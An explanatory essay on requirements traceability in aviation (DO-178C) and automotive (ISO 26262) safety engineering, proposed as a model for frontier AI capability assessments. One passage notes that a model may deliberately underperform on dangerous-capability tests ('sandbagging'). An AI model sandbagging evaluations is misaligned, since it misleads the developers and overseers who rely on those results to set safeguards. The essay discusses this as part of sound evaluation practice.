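# Requirements traceability in safety-critical engineering as a model for AI capability assessment

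## Requirements, hazards, trace links and AI capability assessments

Requirements traceability is the practice in software and systems engineering of recording where each requirement came from and how engineers checked that the system meets it. It matters most where a fault can kill. Engineers who write aircraft software under the DO-178C standard, or design car electronics under ISO 26262, must be able to trace from a hazard to a test and back again.

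Companies that build the most capable AI models now have a similar-looking practice. They describe ways a model could contribute to serious harm, test the model for the abilities involved, and use the results to decide what protection it needs. How far the older practice can guide the newer one depends on a few ideas, mostly from engineering.

### Hazards and requirements

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether a release kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say in how close the city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.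 Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle coming too close to something, rather than a hazard itself. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because nobody wants to prevent it, even though it can lead to harm.

This strictness is useful because a safety constraint then follows from the hazard almost mechanically. Leveson and Thomas invert the wording, so the hazard that aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation becomes the constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. A further constraint requires that if two aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. The handbook follows each hazard with the numbered losses it could cause, and each constraint with the hazard it guards against, both in square brackets.

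A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. "The aircraft shall be safe" fails this standard because no test could settle whether the aircraft meets it. *Introductory Welcome Topics* (2023), a US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) primer for people who buy and build road technology, includes "verifiable" among the marks of a good requirement. It also includes an instruction to number requirements so that other documents can refer to them. Even a sensible constraint may not be checkable yet. Leveson and Thomas's constraint for braking after landing has "TBD" in place of the number of seconds and the rate of deceleration, so no one can test it until those values are filled in.

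### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, while validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones for the real use. FHWA describes this as the difference between asking whether we built the system correctly and whether we built the right system. According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, engineers run verification tests in a controlled environment and compare the results with the approved requirements. It describes validation tests as putting typical users in realistic conditions and comparing the results with the "concept of operations", a description of how people will use the system.

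Leveson and Thomas describe an incident on the Washington state ferries that shows how the two differ. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers drove onto the ferry and switched off their engines, the ferry's movement triggered the devices and disabled the cars. The ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

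In Leveson and Thomas's example, no component of the car failed. A test engineer who rolled a parked car across a yard and saw it disable itself would have been right to record a pass, because the device did what its makers intended. But their intention was wrong for a region where cars routinely travel by boat. Repeating the test would never have revealed that, though a week with ordinary customers on the islands probably would have.

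### The V-model

Engineers often draw a project as a letter V, with time running from left to right. The left side descends from the general to the specific. *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, an archived guide to transport technology projects, lists the steps on this side as a concept of operations, system requirements, high-level design and detailed design. Engineers build the system at the bottom of the V. The right side rises through tests of single units, subsystems and the whole system, and ends with validation.

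Each step on the right faces a step on the left at the same height, and engineers test against that counterpart:

| Going down: what engineers write | Going up: what they check against it |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | System validation |
| System requirements | System verification |
| High-level design | Subsystem verification |
| Detailed design | Unit or device testing |

For the anti-theft device, the top left would hold the company's need (fewer stolen cars) and an account of how customers use the cars. The requirement to disable a car that moves with its engine off would come next, followed by a design with a motion sensor and an engine signal, then the details of the code that reads them. On the way up, engineers would feed the code false sensor readings, bench-test the sensor and code together, and roll a whole car across the yard.

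All three tests would pass, because each compares the device with a document that contains the same oversight. Only the top row of the V could have exposed the problem, and only if somebody had thought of ferries when describing how customers use the cars.

The V model also rests on the assumption, often reasonable, that people can write down most of what they need before they build. FHWA notes that when requirements are unclear at the start, teams often prefer iterative methods, in which they build a first version and use what they learn from it to decide what the next one needs.

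### Trace links and the two directions

The V describes an order of work. To know which test checks which requirement, somebody has to record the connection, and that record is a trace link. Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein gave the standard definition of requirements traceability in 1994. Pinheiro's *Requirements Traceability* quotes it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards, from the requirement's origins, through development and specification, to use in the field and every later revision.

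Engineers follow links forwards when something upstream changes. If the rental company rewrites its requirement, the forward links lead to the code and tests that engineers must revise. Engineers follow links backwards when they find something puzzling downstream, such as a failed test, and want to know what it was for. Traceability is bidirectional when links can be followed both ways.

Gotel and Finkelstein also divided a requirement's history at the point where it is written into the specification. The earlier history covers who asked for the requirement, on what grounds, and after which accident or under which law. The later history covers design, code, tests and use. Each can be traced forwards or backwards. For example, an engineer who follows a faulty component back to its requirement is tracing backwards within the later history. Jarke (1998) therefore counted four kinds of link,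 two on each side of the specification. The later links help people assign responsibility and check compliance, while the earlier ones preserve the reasons for a requirement and the politics around it.

The ferry problem began before the requirement was written, with the assumption that a parked car moves only when somebody is stealing it. If the company had recorded that assumption next to the requirement, an employee who lived on one of the islands might have noticed that it was wrong.

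### The trace matrix

NASA's rule *SWE-052* requires managers of the agency's more critical software projects to keep two-way links between software requirements and higher-level requirements, hazards, design, verification and known defects. They must also link the design to the code. Teams usually keep these links in a trace matrix, a table with a column for each stage of the work, which they fill in from left to right as the project advances. Reading left from a cell gives the backward trace.

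Here is an invented matrix for the anti-theft device:

| Hazard or need | Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: A thief tows a parked car away | R1: Disable the car if it moves while the engine is off | Motion check | T1: Roll a parked car five metres, then try to start it |
| H1: A car loses power in traffic | R2: Never disable the car while the engine is running | *none* | *none* |
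| *none* | *none* | Position log, one entry a minute | T2: Compare the log with a known route |

The second row has a forward gap, meaning a hazard, requirement or harm scenario that no later item addresses. Somebody saw the danger and wrote a requirement, and then nobody built or tested anything to meet it. The third row contains an orphan: code, a test or a capability that traces back to no requirement or scenario. The position log works, and it even has a test, but nothing in the table explains why a device for stopping thieves should record where customers go. (An older NASA text, reproduced in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, has the pleasing pair "orphaned" and "widowed" for requirements with no parent and with no child.)

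An orphan is not always a mistake. NASA tells the project team and its assurance staff to discuss whether the item is necessary. If it is, they add the missing source. Real matrices are more complicated than this one, since one requirement may need several tests and one test may cover several requirements.

Many software teams have no such table. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* that people usually maintain the link between users' requirements and machine-run tests by hand, if they maintain it at all. As a result, engineers can rarely tell which requirements have no test for a given version of their code.

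A full matrix can still mislead, because a filled cell shows only that someone recorded a link. Pinheiro distinguishes the tests a team has assigned to a requirement from the tests that actually check it. Anyone can look up the assigned tests, but unless the rules for making a link are strict enough to guarantee that a test checks the requirement, someone has to read both and judge. The software that Arief and colleagues built to automate this record-keeping is an example of how links can mislead. In the release they describe, the components that connect it to AI models record a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria. A user who forgot to add the missing logic would get a complete chain of links and a pass, even though the criteria had never been checked.

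A worse defect in the invented matrix is that it has no entry for a ferry, and no empty cell shows the omission. A trace matrix exposes gaps only between items that people have written down. A hazard that nobody lists has no row, so the table looks complete without it.

### What an AI capability assessment is

An AI capability assessment combines evaluations and expert judgement to decide whether a model can do something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members of the Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, conduct these assessments. These firms look mainly for three abilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research autonomously.

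An AI capability assessment starts from a harm scenario (the Forum calls it a "threat scenario"), which describes how someone's use of a model, or the model's own behaviour, could lead to serious harm. Developers write these scenarios with specialists, drawing on past cases and projections of what future models will be able to do. For a scenario in which a novice tries to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, the specialists might judge that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most novices.

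Developers then need evaluation tasks, which are individual test items that testers give to a model under stated conditions and score by a stated rule. For the novice, a task could be a question about why a laboratory procedure went wrong, which testers mark against an expert's answer. A set of such questions probes the suspected bottleneck directly. Often a developer can begin with a less laborious check of whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model it has already judged safe enough to release. The most laborious option in the Frontier Model Forum's account is a simulation, in which novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps of the attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is a fairly direct estimate of how much the model helps.

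A low score on an AI capability test is hard to interpret, which is rarely a problem when testing a motion sensor. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may also have prompted it badly. A low score means little without elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do in a test.

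Developers measure results against capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they must act. Firms set these thresholds in advance, in published frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of the kinds listed above. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Forum, reports that every member firm has a published framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, though setting and evaluating the thresholds remains difficult.

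The decision usually has two stages, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes as an "if-then" structure. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the protected model is now safe enough to release or to train further. If it isn't, the developer should pause or restrict the work. Leveson and Thomas's pair of constraints for aircraft is similar, with one rule for preventing the dangerous state and another for responding once it occurs.

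### The comparison

In this comparison, a harm scenario corresponds to a hazard and an evaluation task to a test. A capability threshold corresponds roughly to a requirement, since each is a stated standard for judging a result. This last match is the loosest, because the rental company wrote R1 to get a device that disabled cars, whereas nobody at an AI company writes a requirement for a model that can coach a novice through a dangerous experiment. The developer learns only after training whether the model can do it.

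The Frontier Model Forum already asks for part of what traceability provides. It says assessments should connect what testers observe to specific threat models, with clear reasoning from evidence to conclusions about risk. Under the stricter engineering version, a developer should be able to trace any harm scenario to the evaluation tasks, threshold and decision that depend on it, and any task back to the scenario that justifies running it. This would expose forward gaps (scenarios without tasks) and orphans (tasks without scenarios).

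## How aviation software links each requirement to code and tests

In aviation, trace links are part of the evidence a company shows a regulator before its software may fly. Companies usually follow DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The series began in 1982 and took its present form in a complete rewrite in 1992. The committee behind DO-178C mostly clarified the 1992 version and closed gaps in it. Pothon (2012) writes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee aimed to do this "without raising the bar".

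The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agrees in its matching guidance, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and will consider another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. But a company that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective that applies to its software, and the regulator can ask to see the data behind any of them.

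An objective is a statement that must be true of the software or of the work that produced it, such as "Source Code complies with low-level requirements". DO-178C also describes activities for meeting each objective, but the applicant (the company seeking approval) may propose others. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA reconstruction of the reasoning behind DO-178C, therefore treats the activities as suggestions and builds its account almost entirely from the objectives.

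### How the safety assessment sets the level

The number of objectives depends on how much harm the software could do. Engineers determine this outside DO-178C, in a safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems. Of DO-178C's companion documents, ARP4754A (more recently ARP4754B) covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods. Assessors identify how each aircraft function could fail and sort the failures into five categories by their effect. The software's level matches the worst failure that an error in it could contribute to.

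| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 |
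| D | Minor: a slight loss of margin, or extra work such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds evidence about the inside of the software. At Level D, the applicant shows that the software's top-level requirements reflect what the aircraft system needs and that the finished program meets them, but need not submit the detailed design or source code. Pothon explains that this makes it easier to use off-the-shelf software, whose vendors often withhold both. But a Level D applicant must still be able to retrieve everything needed to regenerate the program, which is difficult without the source code.

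Level A adds only two objectives to those of Level B: a stricter measure of structural coverage (how much of the code the tests exercised) and a check on any machine code that the compiler and similar tools add on their own. Holloway and Graydon conclude that the two levels differ only in the confidence they require. Correct software means the same thing at both levels, but at Level A the applicant needs stronger grounds for believing that the software is correct.

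System engineers work with failure rates. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours of operation. DO-178C assigns software a level but sets no equivalent limit on its failure rate. After a Level A project, the applicant can show that it met 71 objectives, but cannot calculate from them how often the software will fail.

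### The ground-spoiler example

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after touchdown. They destroy the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can grip. Spoilers therefore present two hazards:

- **H1:** The ground spoilers are up while the aircraft is flying. It could lose lift and hit the ground.
- **H2:** The ground spoilers are down while the aircraft is trying to stop. It could run off the end of the runway.

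Assessors would probably class the failure behind H1 as catastrophic, which would put the spoiler software at Level A.

The software has no direct way to detect the ground. It receives signals from the main landing gear, which has a strut on each side, a sprung leg that shortens under the aircraft's weight. Other sensors measure whether the wheels are turning. In this simplified version, the software infers that the aircraft is on the ground when the following is true:

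(left strut compressed AND right strut compressed) OR wheels spinning

The rule looks sensible. Because it needs both struts, one faulty strut sensor cannot raise the spoilers in the air. The wheel signal covers a landing so gentle that the struts have yet to compress. (Wheels also spin just after take-off, but in this example the crew arm the spoilers only for landing.)

### From system requirement to test result

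The table follows the rule down through the chain. Each item records the item it came from.

| Item | Content | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement SR1 | The ground spoilers shall deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground | H1 |
| System requirement SR2 | Armed ground spoilers shall deploy once the aircraft has landed | H2 |
| High-level requirement HLR1 | The software shall command the spoilers to deploy when, and only when, the crew have armed them and either both main struts are compressed or the wheels are spinning | SR1, SR2 |
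| Low-level requirement LLR1 | Every 50 milliseconds, set On_Ground to (Left AND Right) OR Wheels | HLR1 |
| Low-level requirement LLR2 | Every 50 milliseconds, set Deploy to Armed AND On_Ground | HLR1 |
| Source code | `On_Ground := (Left and Right) or Wheels;` | LLR1 |
| Test case TC1 | Left strut compressed, right strut extended, wheels still. Expect On_Ground to be false | LLR1 |
| Test result | Pass, on a named version of the software | TC1, through the procedure that ran it |

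SR2 is there because spoilers that never deployed would satisfy SR1 perfectly. System engineers write both requirements and hand them to the software team.

The software team then writes its own requirements at two levels of detail. George Romanski, who runs the verification company Verocel, explained the difference to Wong (2014) in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. High-level requirements describe how the software behaves at its boundary with the rest of the system, without necessarily reflecting how its code is organised, so HLR1 could stay the same even if the program were completely redesigned. Low-level requirements have enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them, as LLR1 does for the line of code below it.

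TC1 is one of several test cases for LLR1. Another would compress only the right strut, and a third would compress both. A fourth would leave both extended and spin the wheels, which should make On_Ground true. For each test case, testers write a procedure that sets up the inputs and runs the test, and they keep the result. According to Pothon, the link from requirement to test case shows whether every requirement has a test. The link from test case to procedure shows whether testers wrote a procedure for every case, and the link from procedure to result shows whether they ran each procedure.

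Testers also have to try abnormal inputs, such as a strut sensor that sends no signal. Some companies had treated these as extra tests outside the chain. DO-178C now makes clear that they too must come from requirements. This can be awkward, but it helps expose missing requirements. For example, a tester who wants to disconnect the left sensor finds that the table doesn't define what On_Ground should then be. Somebody has to decide, and record the decision as a requirement, before the test can have a correct result.

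A test's expected results have to come from the requirements, never from the code. Romanski warned Wong about tools that read a program and generate tests to match it. Suppose a programmer types "or" between Left and Right by mistake, so that one compressed strut is enough to make On_Ground true. A tool that reads this line would generate a test that expects that result, and the faulty program would pass. TC1 catches the mistake because its author worked from LLR1.

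Since 2011, applicants have had to keep their trace links as a separate type of record. They can choose the format, as long as engineers can follow the links in both directions. The links between high-level and low-level requirements rarely form a neat tree, and Romanski found that the engineers who audit projects kept asking why particular requirements were linked. Verocel therefore began to give each link its own identifier, version and review status, with a written explanation wherever the connection was not obvious. Here the link from HLR1 to SR1 would need an explanation of why struts and wheels are good evidence that the aircraft is on the ground.

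### When a link is missing

A forward gap means that the applicant has not delivered something it promised, or has not shown that it did. If SR2 had no high-level requirement beneath it, the software team would have left out a function and would have to write the requirement and everything that follows from it. If LLR2 had no test case, the code might still be correct, but the applicant would have to write the test, run it and record the result. The FAA expects an applicant to satisfy all the objectives for its level, so arguing that the line is obviously right is not enough.

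Orphans call for more judgement. A programmer might add a command that lets mechanics raise the spoilers for inspection. It works, and mechanics like it. But no requirement mentions it, so no test written from a requirement runs it, and it shows up as code the tests never reached. According to Romanski, such code means that either the requirements are incomplete or the software does something beyond them.

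If the function belongs in the aircraft, the applicant writes the missing requirement and tests the code against it. Otherwise, the function is extraneous code under DO-178C, and the applicant should remove it. Pothon describes one exception that lets the code stay in the source files if the applicant shows that it never reaches the program that runs on the aircraft and that procedures will keep it out of later releases.

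The rule matters even for code that works, because the mechanics' command raises the spoilers without checking On_Ground. This creates a new way for H1 to occur that the people who assessed the aircraft's hazards do not know about.

### Derived requirements

Writing a requirement for the mechanics' command would fill the empty cell but would not settle whether the command is safe. The new requirement would have no parent, since neither SR1 nor SR2 calls for such a command. It would be a derived requirement, meaning one that engineers add during design and that does not follow directly from a higher-level requirement. Any sizable design needs many derived requirements. The applicant must record why each one exists and send it to the system engineers, including those responsible for the safety assessment.

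Suppose the wheel sensors are noisy and sometimes report a spin that isn't happening. A designer adds LLR3, which requires ten successive readings to agree before the software treats the wheels as spinning. At one reading every 50 milliseconds, that takes about half a second. The filter makes H1 less likely, because a brief burst of noise can no longer raise armed spoilers on the approach. But it makes H2 slightly worse, because an aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second, with its struts not yet compressed, covers about 35 metres before the software accepts that the wheels are turning.

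The designer cannot tell whether 35 metres matters, because that depends on the runways the aircraft will use, the brakes, and how much margin other engineers have already used. The safety assessors can judge this, but only if somebody tells them about the filter. Under DO-178C, applicants must pass on derived requirements from the detailed design as well as from the high-level requirements, so LLR3 goes to the assessors even though it looks like minor signal processing. SodiusWillert's *Civil Aviation & Defense Traceability* describes a similar rule in ARP4754A for the level above, where a requirement with no parent among the system requirements gets its own safety analysis.

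Pothon reports that the 2011 revision changed the definition of a derived requirement to depend on its content rather than on whether it has a trace link. A requirement that traces to a parent may therefore still count as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond the parent's. HLR1 is a good candidate. It traces to SR1, but SR1 does not mention struts or wheels, which the software team chose. A team that looked only for empty cells in the right-hand column of the table would miss HLR1, and the safety assessors would not get to ask whether an aircraft could be on the runway without meeting either condition. That question was central to an accident at Warsaw in 1993.

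Pothon adds that applying the definition properly takes an experienced and mature team. Trace links show which requirements have no parent, but someone still has to compare HLR1 with SR1 to see how much HLR1 adds.

### Independent checks

Some objectives need an independent check, which means that someone other than its author must verify an item. The checker can work for the same company, and even on the same team.

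The rule exists because people tend to repeat their own misreadings. A programmer who takes "both struts" to mean "either strut" will write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong answer. The test would pass, and all the trace links would be in place. A second person who reads LLR1 independently has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

Most of the additional demands at Level B are for independent checks. According to Holloway and Graydon, a second person must check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and that both the source code and the finished program comply with the low-level ones. At Level A, the number of objectives that need an independent check rises from 18 to 30, while the total number of objectives barely changes.

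Independent checking is most useful when the checker has something definite to compare. LLR1 and its line of code are almost the same sentence in two notations, so any competent reader can see whether they agree. Comparing HLR1 with SR1 is harder, because the checker has to judge whether compressed struts or spinning wheels count as being "on the ground", a phrase SR1 doesn't define. A checker who knows only software would probably approve HLR1, though one who knows landing gear might object.

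### What DO-178C leaves to others

Holloway and Graydon set out DO-178C's reasoning as an explicit argument. At the top level, the argument is that the software performs its function at an acceptable level of safety because its high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Both reasons concern correctness, and the objectives call for no safety analysis of the software. Inferring safety from correctness therefore depends on the assumption that the system requirements given to the software team are valid and that a separate safety process is working properly alongside. Holloway and Graydon include this assumption in their diagram.

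In V-model terms, DO-178C covers verification and leaves the validation of system requirements to the people working under ARP4754A. This division is deliberate and reasonable, since programmers are poorly placed to judge how an aircraft behaves on a wet runway. But the two groups still depend on each other, because the software team needs system requirements and a software level from the systems team, which in turn needs to receive any derived requirements.

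Holloway and Graydon also found that neither DO-178C nor its official companion, DO-248C, usually explains why a given set of objectives is enough. At Level D, for example, high-level requirements count as a satisfactory refinement if they comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. The documents don't explain why those three properties are sufficient, so Holloway and Graydon could only assert in their diagram that they are. The committee had meant to draft a rationale for every objective early on, which might have settled some of its own debates. Pothon reports that the text came too late for that, although DO-248C now includes it. A reason for each objective falls short of an argument that the objectives are sufficient together, and anyone adapting the list to another field cannot tell from it which objectives matter most.

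Every check on the spoiler software therefore compares one document with another, or the program with a document, and the chain of checks starts at SR1 and SR2. If the system engineers had specified the rule about struts and wheels, HLR1 would repeat it, and the software team would have no derived requirement to send back. The team could then satisfy all 71 objectives, with independent checks wherever Level A requires them, and still deliver software that keeps the spoilers down on a runway where the rule is wrong.

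## How automotive engineers turn hazards into safety requirements

Engineers using DO-178C work from system requirements developed under other documents. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, starts earlier, with the hazards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from a general standard for safety-related electronics, published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics.

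### From the item to the hazardous event

Engineers begin with an item definition, which describes the system or group of systems they will analyse. Nolte and Maurer (2025) write in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* that the definition should cover the laws and standards that apply, the forces the actuators can produce, the item's expected behaviour and driving situations, and its boundary with other systems.

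The boundary matters because engineers assume that everything outside it works. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) analysed ordinary car brakes with antilock, traction and stability control in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a worked example for the US road safety agency. They rated a brake fault that turns the car sideways as less serious than some others, partly because the driver can still steer. The same movement might deserve a stricter rating if the fault were in the steering.

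In the next step, the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers work out how each function of the item could go wrong. The brakes, for example, could act too strongly, too weakly, too late, or when nobody wants them to. Becker and colleagues identified nine hazards for the whole vehicle, including "unintended vehicle deceleration".

A hazard is hard to rate by itself. Sudden full braking is a nuisance in an empty car park but can kill people on a motorway. Engineers therefore combine each hazard with driving situations and call each combination a hazardous event. Becker and colleagues defined 201 situations by varying the speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and number of pedestrians.

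### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers give each hazardous event three ratings:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | No injuries | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Survival uncertain, or death | |
| Exposure (E) | Incredible | Very low probability | Low | Medium | High |
| Controllability (C) | Controllable in general | Simple to control | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | |

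Exposure measures how often cars are in a given situation, such as motorway traffic, regardless of how often their brakes fail. The analysis determines how much work engineers must do to make the fault unlikely, and none of the three ratings estimates how probable the fault is.

Suppose a car brakes with full force at motorway speed when neither the driver nor any other system has requested it. A lorry could hit it from behind, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is routine, so exposure is E4, which Becker and colleagues use for situations that can take up more than 10% of driving time. The driver can't release a pedal that they aren't pressing, and the driver behind has very little time to react. Controllability is therefore C3. (ISO 26262 counts the reactions of everyone involved, including people outside the car.)

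A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The table amounts to addition, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) shows:

| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less, or any rating of 0 | None |

An event with no level needs only ordinary quality management (QM). The motorway example scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is level D. No other combination reaches D, and half of the 36 combinations without a zero get no level. Becker and colleagues also put unintended deceleration at level D.

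Suppose the pump that powers automatic braking can slow the car only moderately. If most following drivers could cope with that, controllability would improve to C2 and the event would drop to level C. Adding a monitor that cancels false braking would not lower the level, because engineers must rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains. Otherwise, the monitor would lower the level that determines how carefully they must build it.

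Low exposure can lower the level even when the harm is just as bad. Becker and colleagues rated a loss of stability during a hard evasive manoeuvre S3 and C3. They rated exposure E2 because such manoeuvres are uncommon, and this gave level B.

The wording of the situation can therefore change the rating. "Motorway driving" is E4, but "motorway driving in the rain with a lorry close behind" might be E2, which would lower a D to a B without any change to the car. Engineers must give each hazard the highest level from any of its situations, but this stops narrow descriptions from lowering the level only if the broad description is also listed.

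### How much the ratings depend on judgement

Engineers have data for rating severity and exposure. Tables relate collision speeds to injuries, and the German car industry association publishes a catalogue of exposure ratings for common situations. Controllability depends more on opinion. Two of the analysts on the brake study agreed on severity and exposure in every situation for unintended acceleration, but for the same motorway bend one rated controllability C2 and the other C3.

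Other evidence is more encouraging. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force. Two engineers reviewed each assessment and agreed about 90% of the time. But they had practised on the same definitions and edge cases beforehand, and they were reviewing existing assessments, which probably makes agreement easier than writing new ones.

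Wu and colleagues also gave the task to nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but were poor at rating them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.51 for severity, 0.32 for exposure and 0.22 for controllability.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers who rate controllability for automated vehicles record the fault tests and observer studies behind each rating, so that a reviewer can trace a C2 rating to evidence beyond a colleague's opinion.

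### From safety goal to test

Every hazardous event with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) needs a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement for the whole vehicle. Engineers break each goal down into functional safety requirements, which describe what the item must do and which part of it must do it. They then write technical safety requirements, which describe how, followed by hardware and software requirements.

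The safety goal in the table below comes from Becker and colleagues, and the functional requirement and test are shortened versions of theirs. Their study stops before the technical stage, so the three requirements in between are invented.

| Item | Content | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event HE1 | The brakes apply full force at motorway speed when nobody has requested it (S3, E4, C3) | Item definition |
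| Safety goal SG4 | Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions | HE1 |
| Functional requirement FSR1 | The brake control module shall detect unintended braking commands, disable electronic braking and warn the driver | SG4 |
| Technical requirement TSR1 | If the car slows by 0.2 g more than requested, cut power to the brake pump and valves within 200 milliseconds | FSR1 |
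| Hardware requirement HW1 | A switch outside the main processor shall cut the power | TSR1 |
| Software requirement SW1 | Every 10 milliseconds, compare actual with requested deceleration. Open the switch after five excesses in a row | TSR1 |
| Test T1 | While the driver brakes lightly, send a false command for full braking. Expect the system to cancel it and warn the driver | SG4, TSR1 |

The 200 milliseconds in TSR1 comes from the time a fault can last before it causes a hazardous event. Becker and colleagues say this time is typically 150 to 250 milliseconds. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels nearly seven metres in 200 milliseconds.

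SG4 has level D, and every requirement below it inherits that level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. In one table of methods for handling software errors, for instance, the standard highly recommends that a level C system degrade gracefully when something fails. For level D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017).

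T1 is a fault-injection test, in which testers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. Becker and colleagues identified and numbered 722 possible causes of unsafe braking commands, then wrote the relevant numbers beside each fault they proposed to inject. A tester who wonders why the plan includes a false braking command can use the number beside it to find the cause, then the unsafe command and the hazard.

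Disabling electronic braking satisfies SG4, but it removes the antilock and stability functions, which makes other hazards more likely. Becker and colleagues argue that this may still be better than letting a faulty function affect how the car moves, and that the system loses the function in a controlled way and tells the driver. The pedal still works the brakes mechanically, and a separate requirement protects that connection, but the same response would be much harder to defend in a car without a driver.

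### Splitting a level between redundant parts

Level D work is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between redundant parts and build each part to a lower level. They can split D into C and A, or into B and B. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the two levels add up to the original level. In the brake example, one processor could calculate the braking command and another could check it, both built to level B. The brakes would act only when the two processors agree.

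The split is valid only if the parts are independent. Suppose each processor misses one fault in a thousand. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault one time in a million. But if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as a pressure sensor that feeds both processors, both miss the same fault about one time in ten thousand, or a hundred times as often.

Becker and colleagues require that a failure in one redundant part's power supply or communication path not affect the other's. Without proof of independence, the higher level applies to both. Even with separate wiring, two processors that run the same faulty code will fail together. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies a similar condition to redundant sensors in automated driving and counts identical functional deficiencies as a shared failure.

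### How this differs from aviation

ISO 26262 includes a clause on hazard analysis, listed in the contents of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part on the concept phase. A brake team can therefore trace SW1 up to the motorway event and its ratings within the standard, whereas the ground-spoiler team in the earlier example received SR1 and SR2 from other engineers.

Aviation sets safety levels by the worst effect of a failure. Under ISO 26262, however, a hazard that could kill may get level A or no level at all if the situation is rare enough or people can usually avoid the harm.

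*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262 with DO-254, aviation's standard for electronic hardware. Both standards call for two-way links between levels of requirements, but ISO 26262 concentrates on safety requirements and lets companies manage the others separately. A workshop mode that pumps the brakes, the car's equivalent of the mechanics' spoiler command, might therefore be left out of the chain of safety requirements if nobody recognised that it affected safety.

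### When nothing has malfunctioned

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from an existing definition of what the item should do and treat electronics that fail to do it as the source of danger. The standard's scope excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the system works when nothing is broken. The draft of Part 8 for the next edition, which went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, has the same exclusion.

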